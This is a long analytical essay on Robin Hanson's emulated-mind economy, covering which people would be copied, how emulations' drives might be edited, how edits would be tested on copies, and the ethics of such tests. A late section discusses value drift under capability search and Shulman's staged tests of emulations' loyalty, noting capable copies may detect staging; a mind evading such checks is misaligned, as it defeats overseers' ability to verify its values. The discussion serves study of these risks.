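Natural selection changes human values slowly, because parents pass on their values unreliably and a generation takes decades. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. A group like that could come to dominate a population, but only after many generations, and the world now changes much faster than that.

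A new copy of an emulation has exactly the same values as the original and can start work at once, without an upbringing. The number of emulations could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, if someone paid.

Hanson argues that a copy of the contract lawyer could borrow the price of the computer it runs on and repay the loan from its wages. The lawyer will agree to the copy if she thinks its life would be worth living even with the debt. Each new copy competes for the same work and pushes the wage down. She keeps making copies until the wage reaches the lowest she would accept, by which time lawyers who want more have lost their clients. A few such lineages are enough, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Hanson means the wage per contract, so a lawyer who drafts twice as fast can underbid her rivals and still earn more per hour, and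 copying therefore favors ability as well as willingness to accept low wages.

Hanson accepts that most productive people today would refuse to work for a bare subsistence wage. But those who refuse would not multiply, so the population would soon have the values of the few original volunteers willing to work for the least. After that, values could change only as fast as people's outlooks drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. Investors could speed up the early stage by lending first to capable people with unusual and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay.

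### Why shy and reckless copiers both lose

Because money buys copies, Hanson expects selection to favour whatever values bring a lineage the highest long-run return on its investments, including investments in training and rest. A lineage that dislikes copying would pass up profitable copies and end up with a smaller share of wealth and population. A lineage that copies itself just because it enjoys the company would grow quickly at first, but its surplus copies would earn less than they cost, so it could afford fewer later and would not end up the largest. Selection would remove luxuries that add nothing to output but keep a holiday that made the next month's work better.

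The same reasoning applies to risk. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that selection would favour values roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods. A lineage's wealth after many months is its starting wealth multiplied by each month's result, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of those results. Suppose a lineage stakes everything each month on a venture that multiplies its wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. One good month and one bad month together multiply its wealth by 0.9, so over time it typically loses about 5% a month, even though the average result is a 5% gain. If it staked only a quarter of its wealth each month, its wealth would typically grow slowly.

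Even small differences in return compound. If two lineages start at equal size and reinvest monthly returns of 10% and 9%, after t months the first is (1.10/1.09)^t times as large as the second, or about 2.5 times as large after 100 months and 96 times after 500. The second lineage grows to about 5,500 times its original size in the first 100 months, but its share of the combined total falls from 50% to 29% over that period, and to 1% by month 500.

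These rates are only illustrative, and 500 months is nearly 42 years, whereas the era Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* lasts only a year or two, with the economy doubling about once a month. If two lineages started at the same size and grew by 100% and 99% a month, the faster one would be only 13% larger after 24 months. For it to be twelve times larger by then, the slower one would have to grow by only 80% a month.

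On Hanson's timetable, then, slight differences in values would compound too slowly to produce dominance. Most of the change would have to come from the initial choices of employers and lenders, who could make a million copies of the candidate they preferred. The book's chapter *Variations* fits this reading, since its leading lineages gain ground only slowly, through chance differences in wealth, further tweaks, and experience of which lineage suits which job.

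### Which traits, and how many originals

The introduction to *The Age of Em* lists about fifty ways emulations would differ from people today while staying close to the human range. Many of these differences don't depend on whom employers choose, and Hanson gives several different causes for them in his chapter summaries.

| Cause | Examples of expected traits |
|---|---|
| Employers scan the most productive people | Smart, conscientious, gritty, mindful, extraverted, agreeable, not neurotic (prone to anxiety and low mood), married, religious, early-rising |
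| Most copies have lived 50 years or more | More trusting, composed and open; less inclined to lie or commit crimes |
| Wages are low | More respect for honour, order and hierarchy; less interest in leisure, travel and variety |
| They live mostly in virtual reality | Beautiful, clean, comfortable |

The first row depends on research about people alive now. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he used many dozens of articles on what correlates with productivity at work. He assumes that the average emulation would differ from the average human in the same direction as productive people do. In a talk about the book, he called the results "weak predictions".

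A correlation is enough for this purpose. If married people are more productive, employers who choose productive people will get more married ones, even if marriage doesn't help anyone work. Even a weak correlation could matter, because the selection is so extreme. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, both follow a bell curve, and employers choose the most productive 1,000 of eight billion people. Their average level of the trait would be higher than that of about 86% of humanity, though about one in seven of them would have less of it than the average person. Nobody knows whether correlations found among ordinary workers hold at such extremes.

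Evidence on pay supports parts of Hanson's list. *Do Personality Traits Affect Productivity?*, from the German labour economics institute IZA, reports that personality explains almost as much of the variation in earnings as cognitive skill does. Neurotic people earn less, as Hanson would expect, but so do agreeable people. Pay is an imperfect measure of output, since agreeable workers may bargain less hard. The experiment behind the article measured performance directly and found that neurotic people did worse and conscientious people did better. Hanson's case is therefore stronger for calm and conscientiousness than for agreeableness.

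His estimate of how many originals the economy would need has varied. In 1994 he thought that the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation. In the 2016 book, most emulations are copies of about a thousand people. He explained in a comment on Overcoming Bias that most product markets have a limited number of suppliers, and that a thousand people, multiplied by a thousand ways to train and tweak them, should supply enough kinds of worker. In the talk he said "the few hundred most productive humans". He may not have meant this as a revision, because he also wrote of a few hundred people when defending the book in 2016.

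The fewer people are scanned and copied, the less useful averages are for predicting what emulations will be like. A reader who reviewed Hanson's book on the site Hardcover argued that, with only several hundred originals, individual peculiarities would matter more than general trends. For example, if one lineage did a tenth of all work and its founder was an atheist, studies linking religion to productivity would be a poor guide to that tenth of the workforce.

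### Would employers want the best workers or the most docile?

Economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, granted that emulation might work but disagreed with him about whom employers would copy. In a review on Econlib, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. Hanson often predicts what emulations will do from what people usually do in similar circumstances. Caplan argued that most of those predictions would fail if the originals were unusual enough.

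Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have already varied greatly in how long they work and how much they submit to others. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers today accept much more overt ranking and domination than foragers would have. We still understand all these people by comparing them with ourselves. Hanson thought the best comparison for emulations was with the most productive people alive, who are not motivated by threats of pain.

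Caplan replied on Econlib that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit, so terror looks useless because it drives them away. His counterexample was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. He added that past slave owners used rewards as well as threats partly because they couldn't tell how much each slave could do. Copying would solve this problem, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death pressure, record what they achieve, and demand as much from all the others (Caplan 2016).

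The Soviet example suggests that fear can drive skilled people, but it is weak evidence about docility, because Stalin needed those scientists for their physics. The plan for testing copies also has a practical weakness, which Peter McCluskey raised in a comment on Caplan's post. If emulations run a thousand times faster than humans, an owner who checks on them once a day leaves them alone for about three years of their own time. A short trial might show how fast a copy can draft a standard contract, but it would show much less about how well she would manage a department for three years.

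In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports that personality researchers class docility as part of passivity, which is associated mainly with neuroticism and to some extent with agreeableness. An owner who chose docile minds would therefore tend to get anxious ones, who are usually less productive. Hanson found no data on docility in records of slave prices from the American South, where buyers paid more for craft skills and for a guarantee that a slave would not run away. The premium for that guarantee gives Caplan some support, because not running away is part of what he means by docility.

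However, docility might not save an employer much in wages. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that if emulations must accept the market wage or not exist, docile emulations would cost the same as demanding ones. Any savings would have to come from less supervision and less sabotage.

Hanson also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan went through them on Econlib and put the error rate at about 80%. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% from the same notes and attributed half of those errors to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be robot-like. Neither number measures accuracy, since there is no em economy to compare the book with, but they do indicate how many of its details depend on who gets copied. Caplan made the same point in an answer quoted in Hanson's *My Questions For Bryan*, and added that no standard academic theory covers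 the choice of whom to copy.

Caplan is right about that gap, but his own answer doesn't fill it. Hanson can at least cite research on productive workers, which is most relevant to jobs that need initiative. Caplan's prediction is more plausible for routine work that an owner can measure easily.

The law would also affect which emulations are copied. The first scans would kill the people scanned, so Hanson expects volunteers who have good reason to think their copies will be well treated. But he concedes that if slavery were legal and even one productive emulation were enslaved, its copies could fill every job for which slavery was efficient.

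### What selection cannot do

Employers can copy only people they can scan. Hanson expects the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers. In 1994 he also thought that many might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, because permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. Neither group is representative of humanity. The Hardcover reviewer suspected that people who agree to a fatal scan would be unusual in other ways too, and employers would copy those unusual traits along with the skills.

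Selection is also limited to minds that already exist, so an employer may find a lawyer who needs only five hours of sleep, but not one who needs none. After scanning, copies of one person diverge with experience, which adds some variety, and the employer can keep the ones that turn out best. Hanson thought copies would deliberately become different from one another. As evidence, he claimed without citing a study that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins reared apart.

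An employer also has to copy a whole person, with all of that person's traits. Suppose a job calls for someone in the top thousandth of humanity on each of several unrelated traits. Among eight billion people, about 8,000 would qualify on two traits, about eight on three, and probably nobody on four. If the traits tend to exclude each other, as docility and calm may, even fewer people would qualify. An employer who insists on low jealousy must usually accept less legal skill, or less of some other trait.

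Sexual reproduction gets around this problem by mixing parents' genes, so a child can have one parent's patience and the other's talent. Copying doesn't combine traits from different people. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a thought experiment about a society of clones, describes the resulting population as a set of clumps, each centred on one original. If there are only a few originals, the population may contain none of humanity's rarer extremes. An employer who wanted one lawyer's judgement and another's calm would have to find a third person with both or edit an emulation.

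## How an emulation's drives could be altered

An employer that can't find the right person to copy could try to change the emulation of someone it has already scanned. Changing simulated brain cells at random would mostly do damage, so the employer would first want to know which part of the brain a drive comes from.

### Inborn drives and learned goals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an answer in a series of posts on brain-like AI. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes argues that its signals initially help the animal no more often than chance, and that it becomes useful only by learning. The Steering Subsystem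 consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, at the base of the brain, and its circuits work from birth because genes specify them.

Genes still give the learning part rules for learning and a large-scale wiring plan, but no learned content. What it learns depends heavily on reward signals from the steering part. Byrnes's next post, *Two subsystems*, gives the example of a squirrel whose brainstem rewards it for burying nuts in autumn. With different rewards, a similar learning system would learn to do something else.

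The steering part has no access to abstract ideas. It can respond to an empty stomach or a looming shadow, but it has no circuit for debt or partnership in a law firm. Those concepts form in the cortex during a person's life, in neurons that genes could not have specified in advance. In Byrnes's view, drives come from the steering part, and learned goals such as getting out of debt develop as the two parts interact.

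### How good the evidence is

Some of the best evidence comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes they use. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions contain the most types. They explain this with the same division that Byrnes uses, between a general learning system, which can grow by repeating the same few parts, and instincts, which each need their own circuit. The atlases fit Byrnes's theory well, but they don't show that the cortex is useless at birth, because a count of cell types reveals little about how the cells are first connected.

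Byrnes has a more direct argument about wiring. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals before passing them on. He doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each connection, and notes that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the mixing is partly random, the cells that receive the mixed signals must learn to use them. He also cites researchers who find that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's movements, though he admits that evidence from infants is hard to interpret. By three months, a baby has had about four million waking seconds to learn.

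He is confident mainly because the theory has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. Other people can't easily check this, and he may have noticed its successes more than its failures.

Many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Cortical regions take on much the same jobs in nearly everyone, which supports this view. Byrnes would reply that the same inputs arrive at the same places in everyone, so similar learning produces similar specialised regions. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process vision. This shows that the cortex is flexible, but a flexible region could still start with a useful bias.

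Anyone editing an emulation's drives would need to know where in the brain those drives are located. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists proposed modules for fear, disgust and jealousy, and notes that a module need not occupy a single place. If some of these modules lie partly in the cortex, an editor who changed only the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave those parts unchanged.

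Chen and Macosko place compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering part along with hunger and thirst. Someone who cut into it to remove an unwanted drive could therefore damage the lawyer's kindness too. The division can also wrongly suggest that deep regions produce only crude urges, as did the discredited "triune brain" theory, which placed a mammal's finer feelings in a layer above a reptile's instincts.

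### Why removing a drive may not remove a goal

The lawyer is an adult when the firm scans her, so her drives have already shaped what she wants over decades. If the firm silenced the source of a drive, the goals and habits she had learned from it would still be in her cortex.

Byrnes similarly thinks an artificial mind would need an inborn curiosity drive early in its training but could probably do without it later. By then it would have learned that new information helps it get things done, so it would keep looking for it. If an employer removed one of an emulation's drives, the behavior it produced might also continue. If the lawyer has learned that partners earn more and choose their own cases, she may still pursue a partnership after it has stopped giving her any inborn satisfaction.

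Some goals would fade. In one of the simplest models of learning from reward, the brain keeps an estimate V of how rewarding something will be. After each experience it corrects the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is the reward it actually received. If an edit reduces r to zero, the share of the old value that remains after n experiences is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, about half remains after seven experiences. A pleasure that the lawyer tests every day would lose half its pull in a week, but one that she tests only at her annual review would take seven years. Real unlearning is less tidy, since old responses often return after a break.

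The firm's own methods could prevent even this fading of old habits. Suppose the firm silences the drive and then starts a fresh copy of the lawyer each morning from the same saved state. Every copy begins with the old habits at full strength, and the firm deletes it before it has unlearned them. To benefit from the edit, the firm would have to keep one edited copy running for months or years, save its new state, and accept whatever else had changed in that time.

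Deleting the learned goals directly would be harder, because they are part of an enormous set of unlabelled connections. The firm could instead try to raise an emulation from infancy without the drive, but that would produce a different person, who would also need legal training.

The steering part does have some settings that change with experience, and these might be easier to edit. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive as it wins more fights, and one in rats that permanently raises their appetite for salt after repeated salt shortages. He thinks such mechanisms may involve only a few adjustable numbers, perhaps just one. If human drives have similar settings, an editor could try returning one to an earlier value, though the editor would first have to find the connection that stores it.

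### What a tweak would consist of

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) suggests that engineers could alter emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery and genetic changes. The paper doesn't go into detail, but three kinds of adjustment show what this might involve.

One way to alter an emulation's drives would be to weaken receptors, the proteins that make cells respond to particular chemicals. In a sufficiently detailed model, each group of receptors has a number g that sets how strongly they respond. To weaken them by 30% in one region, an editor would multiply g by 0.7 only for the cells in that region. The nearest medical equivalent is a drug, but a drug in the blood also reaches the same receptors elsewhere. Antidepressants that act on serotonin can cause nausea partly because the gut has serotonin receptors too. Scott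 Alexander notes in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* that an emulation has no body to suffer side effects.

Living brains often adapt to a drug by making more or fewer receptors, and a faithful emulation would do the same. An editor could block the adaptation by holding the number of receptors constant, which a doctor cannot do. But this works only if the model includes receptors, which an ordinary connectome leaves out.

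**Silencing a cell type.** Someone editing an emulation could stop every neuron of one type from firing, without surgery and perhaps only during working hours. Surgeons can destroy a small area of a biological brain, but the damage is permanent and includes neighbouring cells of other types. Researchers can be more precise in animals by giving one type of neuron a light-sensitive protein, then switching those cells off with light from an optical fibre.

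Chen and Macosko report that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea, the need for air or a state like social isolation. This suggests that some drives have specific sources, but it doesn't show that switching those cells off would remove the drive, because a group of cells can be enough to cause thirst without being the only cause. The human evidence is weaker still. In a few patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity, but an electrode affects many kinds of cell at once.

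A cell type can also have several functions. According to Byrnes, the circuits that respond to undernourishment produce the feeling of hunger, make food rewarding, lower fertility and reduce sensitivity to pain. Silencing all of these circuits so that an emulation could work without meal breaks would change all four effects.

**Clamping a hormone** means holding its level constant. Doctors can raise or lower a hormone with injections or drugs, but the patient's glands respond to the treatment, and the level rises and falls between doses. In an emulation without glands, the software has to supply the hormone levels, and a constant level is the easiest to supply. A crude emulation might therefore have all its hormones clamped from the start, and its builders would have to do extra work to restore the daily rhythms of a living person. Some hormones also act slowly by changing which genes a cell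 uses, so a model that left out gene activity would miss part of their effect.

Restoring a saved copy of the emulation would undo any of these changes exactly, whereas a patient who stops taking a drug needs time to recover and may never do so. But restoring the copy would also erase everything the emulation had learned since the copy was made.

### Testing edits on copies

Nobody understands the brain well enough to predict which tweaks would help, so employers would have to experiment. Shulman imagines running thousands or even millions of copies with different changes, keeping the ones that perform best and deleting the rest. He expects most changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill.

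The difficulty is that when very few edits work, even a good test will mostly pick out useless ones. Suppose the firm tries 10,000 edits on the lawyer, and only 10 of them would improve her work. If each test wrongly passes 5% of the useless edits and correctly passes 80% of the helpful ones, the results look like this:

| Tests passed | Helpful edits left | Useless edits left | Share that really help |
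|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| One | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% |
| Two | About 6 | About 25 | 20% |
| Three | About 5 | About 1 | 80% |

A firm that stopped after one test would be wrong about more than 98% of the edits it adopted. After three tests, it would be right about four in five of the edits it adopted, but it would have rejected half of the edits that worked.

These figures assume that the errors in each test are independent of those in the others. The firm could get rid of lucky results by using fresh copies and new contracts each time, but this would not fix a fault in how it scores the work. An edit that makes the lawyer faster and more careless will pass any number of tests that count only finished pages.

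Copies have an advantage over patients in a drug trial because they all start as the same person in the same state. Their performance would still vary, because brains amplify small disturbances and some contracts are harder than others. Suppose the lawyer's output typically varies by 10% between runs. If the firm already knows her normal output accurately, it would need about 6.2 × (10%/δ)² edited copies to detect an improvement of size δ with the error rates above. That is about seven copies for a 10% improvement and about 620 for a 1% improvement.

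To look for 1% improvements among 10,000 edits, the firm would have to run 6.2 million copies in the first round alone. At the $40,000 an hour estimated in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, running each copy for an hour would cost about $250 billion in total. The compression hoped for in the memo might reduce that to between $250 million and $800 million. Early employers would probably test far fewer edits and look only for large effects. Hanson's forecast of a thousand useful tweaks therefore depends on both cheap computing and knowledge of the brain.

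The firm would also need an accurate copy to start from. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose functional tests to decide how faithful an emulation has to be, and the firm would want to run such tests before editing. Otherwise an edit that seemed to improve the lawyer might only be correcting a fault in her scan, and would not help an emulation without that fault.

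### What the tests would miss

Sotala acknowledges that modifications could cause long-term problems that nobody has seen, and suggests testing the copies intensively over an extended period. At five times human speed, a ten-year trial would take two years and, by the memo's estimate, cost about $700 million for each copy. If the emulation's rules for how synapses change were slightly wrong, its builders couldn't easily tell whether the edit or those rules had caused a copy to deteriorate.

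Testing would also miss rare harms. If 620 copies show no sign of a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, nearly 5,000 of a million copies sold to employers would break down.

A company that tests its emulated lawyer only for drafting speed and accuracy may not notice that she has stopped warning clients against bad deals. It could add a test for that, but it can't test for every quality her clients rely on, because the clients themselves haven't noticed some of them.

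Edits can also interact. Ten tweaks that each help on their own can be combined in 1,023 ways, some of which may be harmful. Shulman adds that some improvements might depend on the quirks of the person tested, so a firm would have to repeat the tests for emulations of other people. He expects this to favour large groups of copies descended from one person, because the copies could share everything they learned about themselves.

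### Permanent concentration

Alexander's review describes two edits that he thinks employers would find hard to resist. The first is a permanent version of the focus that people get from stimulants such as Adderall or modafinil. The main drawbacks of these drugs are addiction and damage to health, but he argues that neither would matter much to an employer who could limit the effect to certain parts of the brain and reload any worker who went wrong. He fears that emulations would become neurologically unable to let their minds wander at work, because if one that drafts contracts started wondering about philosophy, its employer would increase the dose.

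Of the edits in this section, this one seems the most likely to happen. Drugs already produce something like it, concentration is easy to measure, and a large effect would show up in a small trial. But Alexander goes too far when he says that employers would have no reason not to use it on every worker all the time. They would already have chosen people who concentrate well, so the gain might be small. A lawyer whose mind never wandered might also miss problems outside the clause she was reading, as she might if her default mode network were deleted.

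### Who holds the reward switch

Alexander's second edit is reward control, which means directly setting the signals that make a mind find something rewarding. Its extreme form is called wireheading, after the wires researchers have put into the reward centres of animals' brains. Alexander remarks that Hanson wrote a book about emulated minds without using the word.

The effect depends on who controls an emulation's rewards. An emulation that controlled its own could enjoy itself at any time, so Alexander thinks how much leisure it had would no longer matter. It might also stop working. In Hanson's competitive economy, lineages that rewarded themselves all day would earn nothing and make few copies, so most surviving emulations would be those that left their rewards alone or tied them to their work.

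Alexander thinks the worker would be worse off than a slave if the employer controlled the switch. Hanson expects little slavery among emulations, partly because slaves are less productive than free workers. But slaves are less productive largely because they don't want to do the work, and reward control could make emulations want to do it. Combined with permanent concentration, it could produce people who think only about their task and never wish to think about anything else.

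This is a serious objection to Hanson, because his argument relies on a fact about human motivation that the technology might change. But reward control would be harder to use well than Alexander suggests, because rewards also affect what an emulation learns. If the firm rewards the lawyer whenever she finishes a contract, she will learn to finish contracts, including bad ones. Chen and Macosko describe how, when a brain's reward signals no longer match what is good for it, the learning part goes on pursuing the wrong goal efficiently, as when people overeat processed sugar. An employer that replaced the lawyer's own satisfaction in good work would have to define good work precisely enough to reward it, but her judgement about what makes work good may be the main thing the employer is paying for.

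### When the search changes the values

An employer could repeat the testing loop many times, starting each round from the winners of the last. If it scored the copies only on intelligence, it would be using an evolutionary algorithm to breed cleverer minds without understanding how they worked. Because the score would not measure their values, an edit that made a copy slightly cleverer would win its round even if it also made the copy less kind.

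Small changes could add up quickly. Suppose that each accepted edit shifts some value, such as concern for strangers, by a tenth of the standard deviation among people. If the shifts go in random directions, 100 edits will typically move the value by one standard deviation, which is within the ordinary human range. If cleverness and indifference tend to come together, all 100 edits could shift it the same way, by a total of ten standard deviations, far beyond any human who has ever lived. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

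Emulations would at least start with human values, an advantage over building a mind from nothing. The search might also produce an emulation clever enough to work out how to continue without further damage, ideally before much had gone wrong. To make this more likely, the operators could leave long gaps between rounds so that each generation had time to improve the method. Or they could stop when the emulations were only slightly cleverer than people today, and ask them to design a safe AI instead.

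Both plans require patience from everyone who has the technology. Shulman thinks competition would discourage it. If an edit raised productivity but risked causing insanity or changing values, the firms that used it could drive out those that refused. The people in charge might not be the most careful either. The first emulations would come from people willing to undergo a fatal scan, and those who ran such a search on themselves would have to tolerate creating many broken copies.

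Employers could test emulations' values as well as their intelligence. Shulman suggests staging situations, running exhaustive psychological tests and observing the software directly, then deleting copies frequently so that none has time to change. Because each copy starts from the same saved state, it can't learn from earlier tests how to pass the next one. But the most capable copies would be the most likely to guess that a situation was staged. In a later paper, *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) names three qualities that would be reassuring in the first widely used emulations: mental stability, loyalty to the existing order or to humanity, and humane moral feelings. A search for intelligence alone would not select for these qualities.

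Emulations that edited their own motives would face a similar danger. Sotala thinks that removing boredom and fatigue would give an emulation a clear advantage over humans. But he also gives the example of an emulation that is distressed by the deaths of friends and edits itself to believe they are still alive. Afterwards it may see nothing to repair. Sotala calls this wireheading too, because the mind has made itself feel that its goals are met when they aren't.

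Even if it causes no delusion, an edit might leave a mind less able to pursue its original goals. As safeguards, Sotala mentions proving mathematically that a change preserves the mind's goals, or testing the change on copies. A proof requires an exact statement of the goals, which nobody could write for a human brain if Byrnes is right about how it stores them. That leaves testing, which can miss harmful effects. A tester could easily misjudge an edit that removes boredom, for example, because boredom wastes time in a one-hour trial but over a year may make a researcher abandon an approach that isn't working.

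### Consent and harm to test copies

If emulations are conscious, the testing loop is an experiment on people. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg says that a suffering emulation is as bad as a suffering human, and that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. He told Gizmodo that some emulations might have lives not worth living or be unable to say what they wanted.

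Deliberate editing would create many more such cases than faulty scanning. In the lawyer's trial, the first round needed 6.2 million copies. If half of the edits did the kind of damage Shulman expects, about three million of those copies would be impaired or mentally ill. The number rises as the firm looks for smaller improvements, because detecting them takes more copies.

Sandberg also asks when it would be right to switch off a damaged emulation, and whether to store it indefinitely instead. A stored emulation could possibly be repaired later. But at a petabyte each, the copies from that single round would fill more than six million petabytes, unless the firm stored only each copy's differences from the original.

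Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, examine the ethics through a fictional emulation called Emma. Her makers build her from the scans of thousands of volunteers, and at first she is barely coherent. They repeatedly put her in false situations, including staged escapes. Whenever she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. This stage lasts about ten million years of her time and just under two years of theirs. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, including deceiving her, brainwashing her, making her suffer and destroying many distinct versions of her.

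Hanson's ems would count deleting a copy as lost memory rather than death, but that wouldn't excuse the suffering of a copy who spent an hour in terror before being deleted.

Consent might answer some of these objections. The lawyer could agree to the tests before her scan, and every copy would remember agreeing. Some people might agree sincerely, particularly if they cared more about the success of their lineage than about any one copy. But they would be agreeing to something they couldn't foresee, on behalf of copies who might change their minds once a test began. Unlike an ordinary medical volunteer, a copy could withdraw only if the firm let it.

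Consent counts for much less if an emulation gives it after being edited. Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma's makers have shaped her through deception and brainwashing, her agreement can't justify what they do to her. Parents also shape their children's values without asking them, but good parents do it largely for the child's sake, and the child can usually think over what they teach and reject it. Emma's makers delete her objection and make her averse to reflecting on her values.

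Someone else could also consent on the copy's behalf, as parents do for a newborn who needs experimental treatment. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* defends this for the first digital minds, provided that whoever consents has the patient's interests at heart and isn't mainly concerned with the experiment's success. An attempt to repair a damaged emulation could meet that condition, but a trial of whether the lawyer drafts faster without her fear of failure probably could not, because the benefit goes to the firm.

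In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2016) proposes judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with the real one. Under that rule, researchers could try edits on emulated mice first, with the care they owe to living mice. This would spare some human copies from testing, but results in mice can't show how an edit would affect a lawyer's judgement.

*Sims and Vulnerability* relies more on institutional design than on individual conscience to protect emulations, and prefers many competing institutions to a single central one. This preference is hard to reconcile with Shulman's warning that competition would push firms towards riskier edits. Competition could protect emulations who were free to leave a bad employer for a better one, but it would do little for a test copy that exists for an hour on its owner's computer and doesn't know it is in a test.

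## Removing the drive for sex and pair bonding

Of the three drives, sex seems the easiest to remove, since emulations don't need it to reproduce and it takes time and attention they could spend on paid work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that competition gives them a reason to suppress it. He imagines tweaks that act like castration, perhaps with a switch the emulation controls, and thinks many of the most productive emulations might accept them. Yet he assumes for the rest of the book that emulations keep modestly strong desires for sex and lasting partnerships.

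### Hanson's reasons and Alexander's reply

Hanson notes that castrated men tended to have less sexual desire, but they often wanted to marry and many had active sex lives, so he thinks even eunuch-like emulations might want partners. He also thinks sex and pair bonding are too deeply embedded in human nature to remove easily, at least early on. He expects emulations to have weaker inclinations rather than to lose whole capacities, and he expects the features people share with most mammals to last longest.

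His third reason is that a world without sex is harder to work out. That is a fair reason to choose an assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

Alexander wrote in his *Book Review* that he could already suppress a person's sexuality with enough Paxil, an antidepressant, and expected emulations to lose theirs "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em". Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that our behaviours and brain modules arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repurpose them than to discard them. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, and workers who attend to relationships often beat those who focus only on the task.

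A reader's comment under Hanson's post supports Alexander's case, though it isn't specifically about sex. An improved emulation can be copied until it takes over a whole industry, so even a small improvement is worth a lot to whoever finds it. Hanson's argument about human nature therefore fails if even one lineage of emulations is a successful exception.

But the improvement may be very small. Hanson expects short-lived copies, called spurs, to do most of the work, often in tasks of about an hour. A spur of the contract lawyer would have no time off with her husband, so suppressing her sexuality would save only the time she spends distracted during that hour. If that were 2% of the hour, or 72 seconds, the edit would be worthwhile only if it reduced her output by less than 2% in other ways. Under the assumptions of the earlier testing example, the firm would need about 155 edited copies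 to detect a gain of that size. The edit would save more time in longer-lived copies, which do have time off.

### The circuit in male mice

The best evidence that an editor could remove the sex drive cleanly comes from male mice. *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward* (Bayless, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces a circuit that links two small groups of neurons. The first group is in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region that helps a male recognise a strange mouse as female, and it releases substance P, a slow-acting chemical signal. The second group, in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, has receptors for substance P and connects to regions that control movement and pleasure.

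*Stanford Medicine scientists locate key brain circuit* (Goldman, 2023) reports that stimulating the first group of cells in male mice made activity in the second build up over about 90 seconds. After another 10 to 15 minutes, the males went through the whole mating sequence. When the researchers activated the second group directly, males tried to mate even with inanimate objects. These mice normally need five days to recover after ejaculating, but with the preoptic cells switched on they started again within a second. When the researchers silenced the same cells, the males didn't mate at all, and the team noticed no other effects.

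These cells are an excellent target for someone editing an emulation. But the team could detect only the effects it looked for, and a mouse study can't show whether the change would make a person worse at their job. The researchers also used males that had never mated, so the result is weak evidence about adults with decades of sexual experience. Nirao Shah, the senior author, thinks people very likely have similar cells, but nobody has found them yet.

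Stopping an animal from mating may not remove its interest in sex. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, a 2026 review, rodents with damage to the preoptic area stop copulating but still investigate potential mates. Damage to the bed nucleus reduces both behaviors. Such damage is less precise than silencing one type of cell, but the more precise method may also leave mice interested in sex. An employer who wanted the lawyer's full attention would care mostly about removing her interest.

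Removing the sex drive at the bed nucleus instead would risk changing other behavior. Silencing the substance P cells there greatly reduces aggression as well as mating, according to *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*. *CaMKIIa+ neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* found that another group of cells in the region helps set the pace of both sex and sugar consumption in rats. Silencing the wrong cells might therefore also change how eagerly an emulation pursued other rewards.

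An emulation built from wiring alone might lose much of this drive by accident, because it would lack the slow build-up that substance P causes.

### The circuit in female mice

The lawyer is a woman, so the male circuit may not describe her brain well. *Hormonal and circuit mechanisms controlling female sexual behavior* identifies three main regions involved in sexual behavior in female rodents: the ventromedial hypothalamus, the preoptic area and the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. All three respond to sex hormones.

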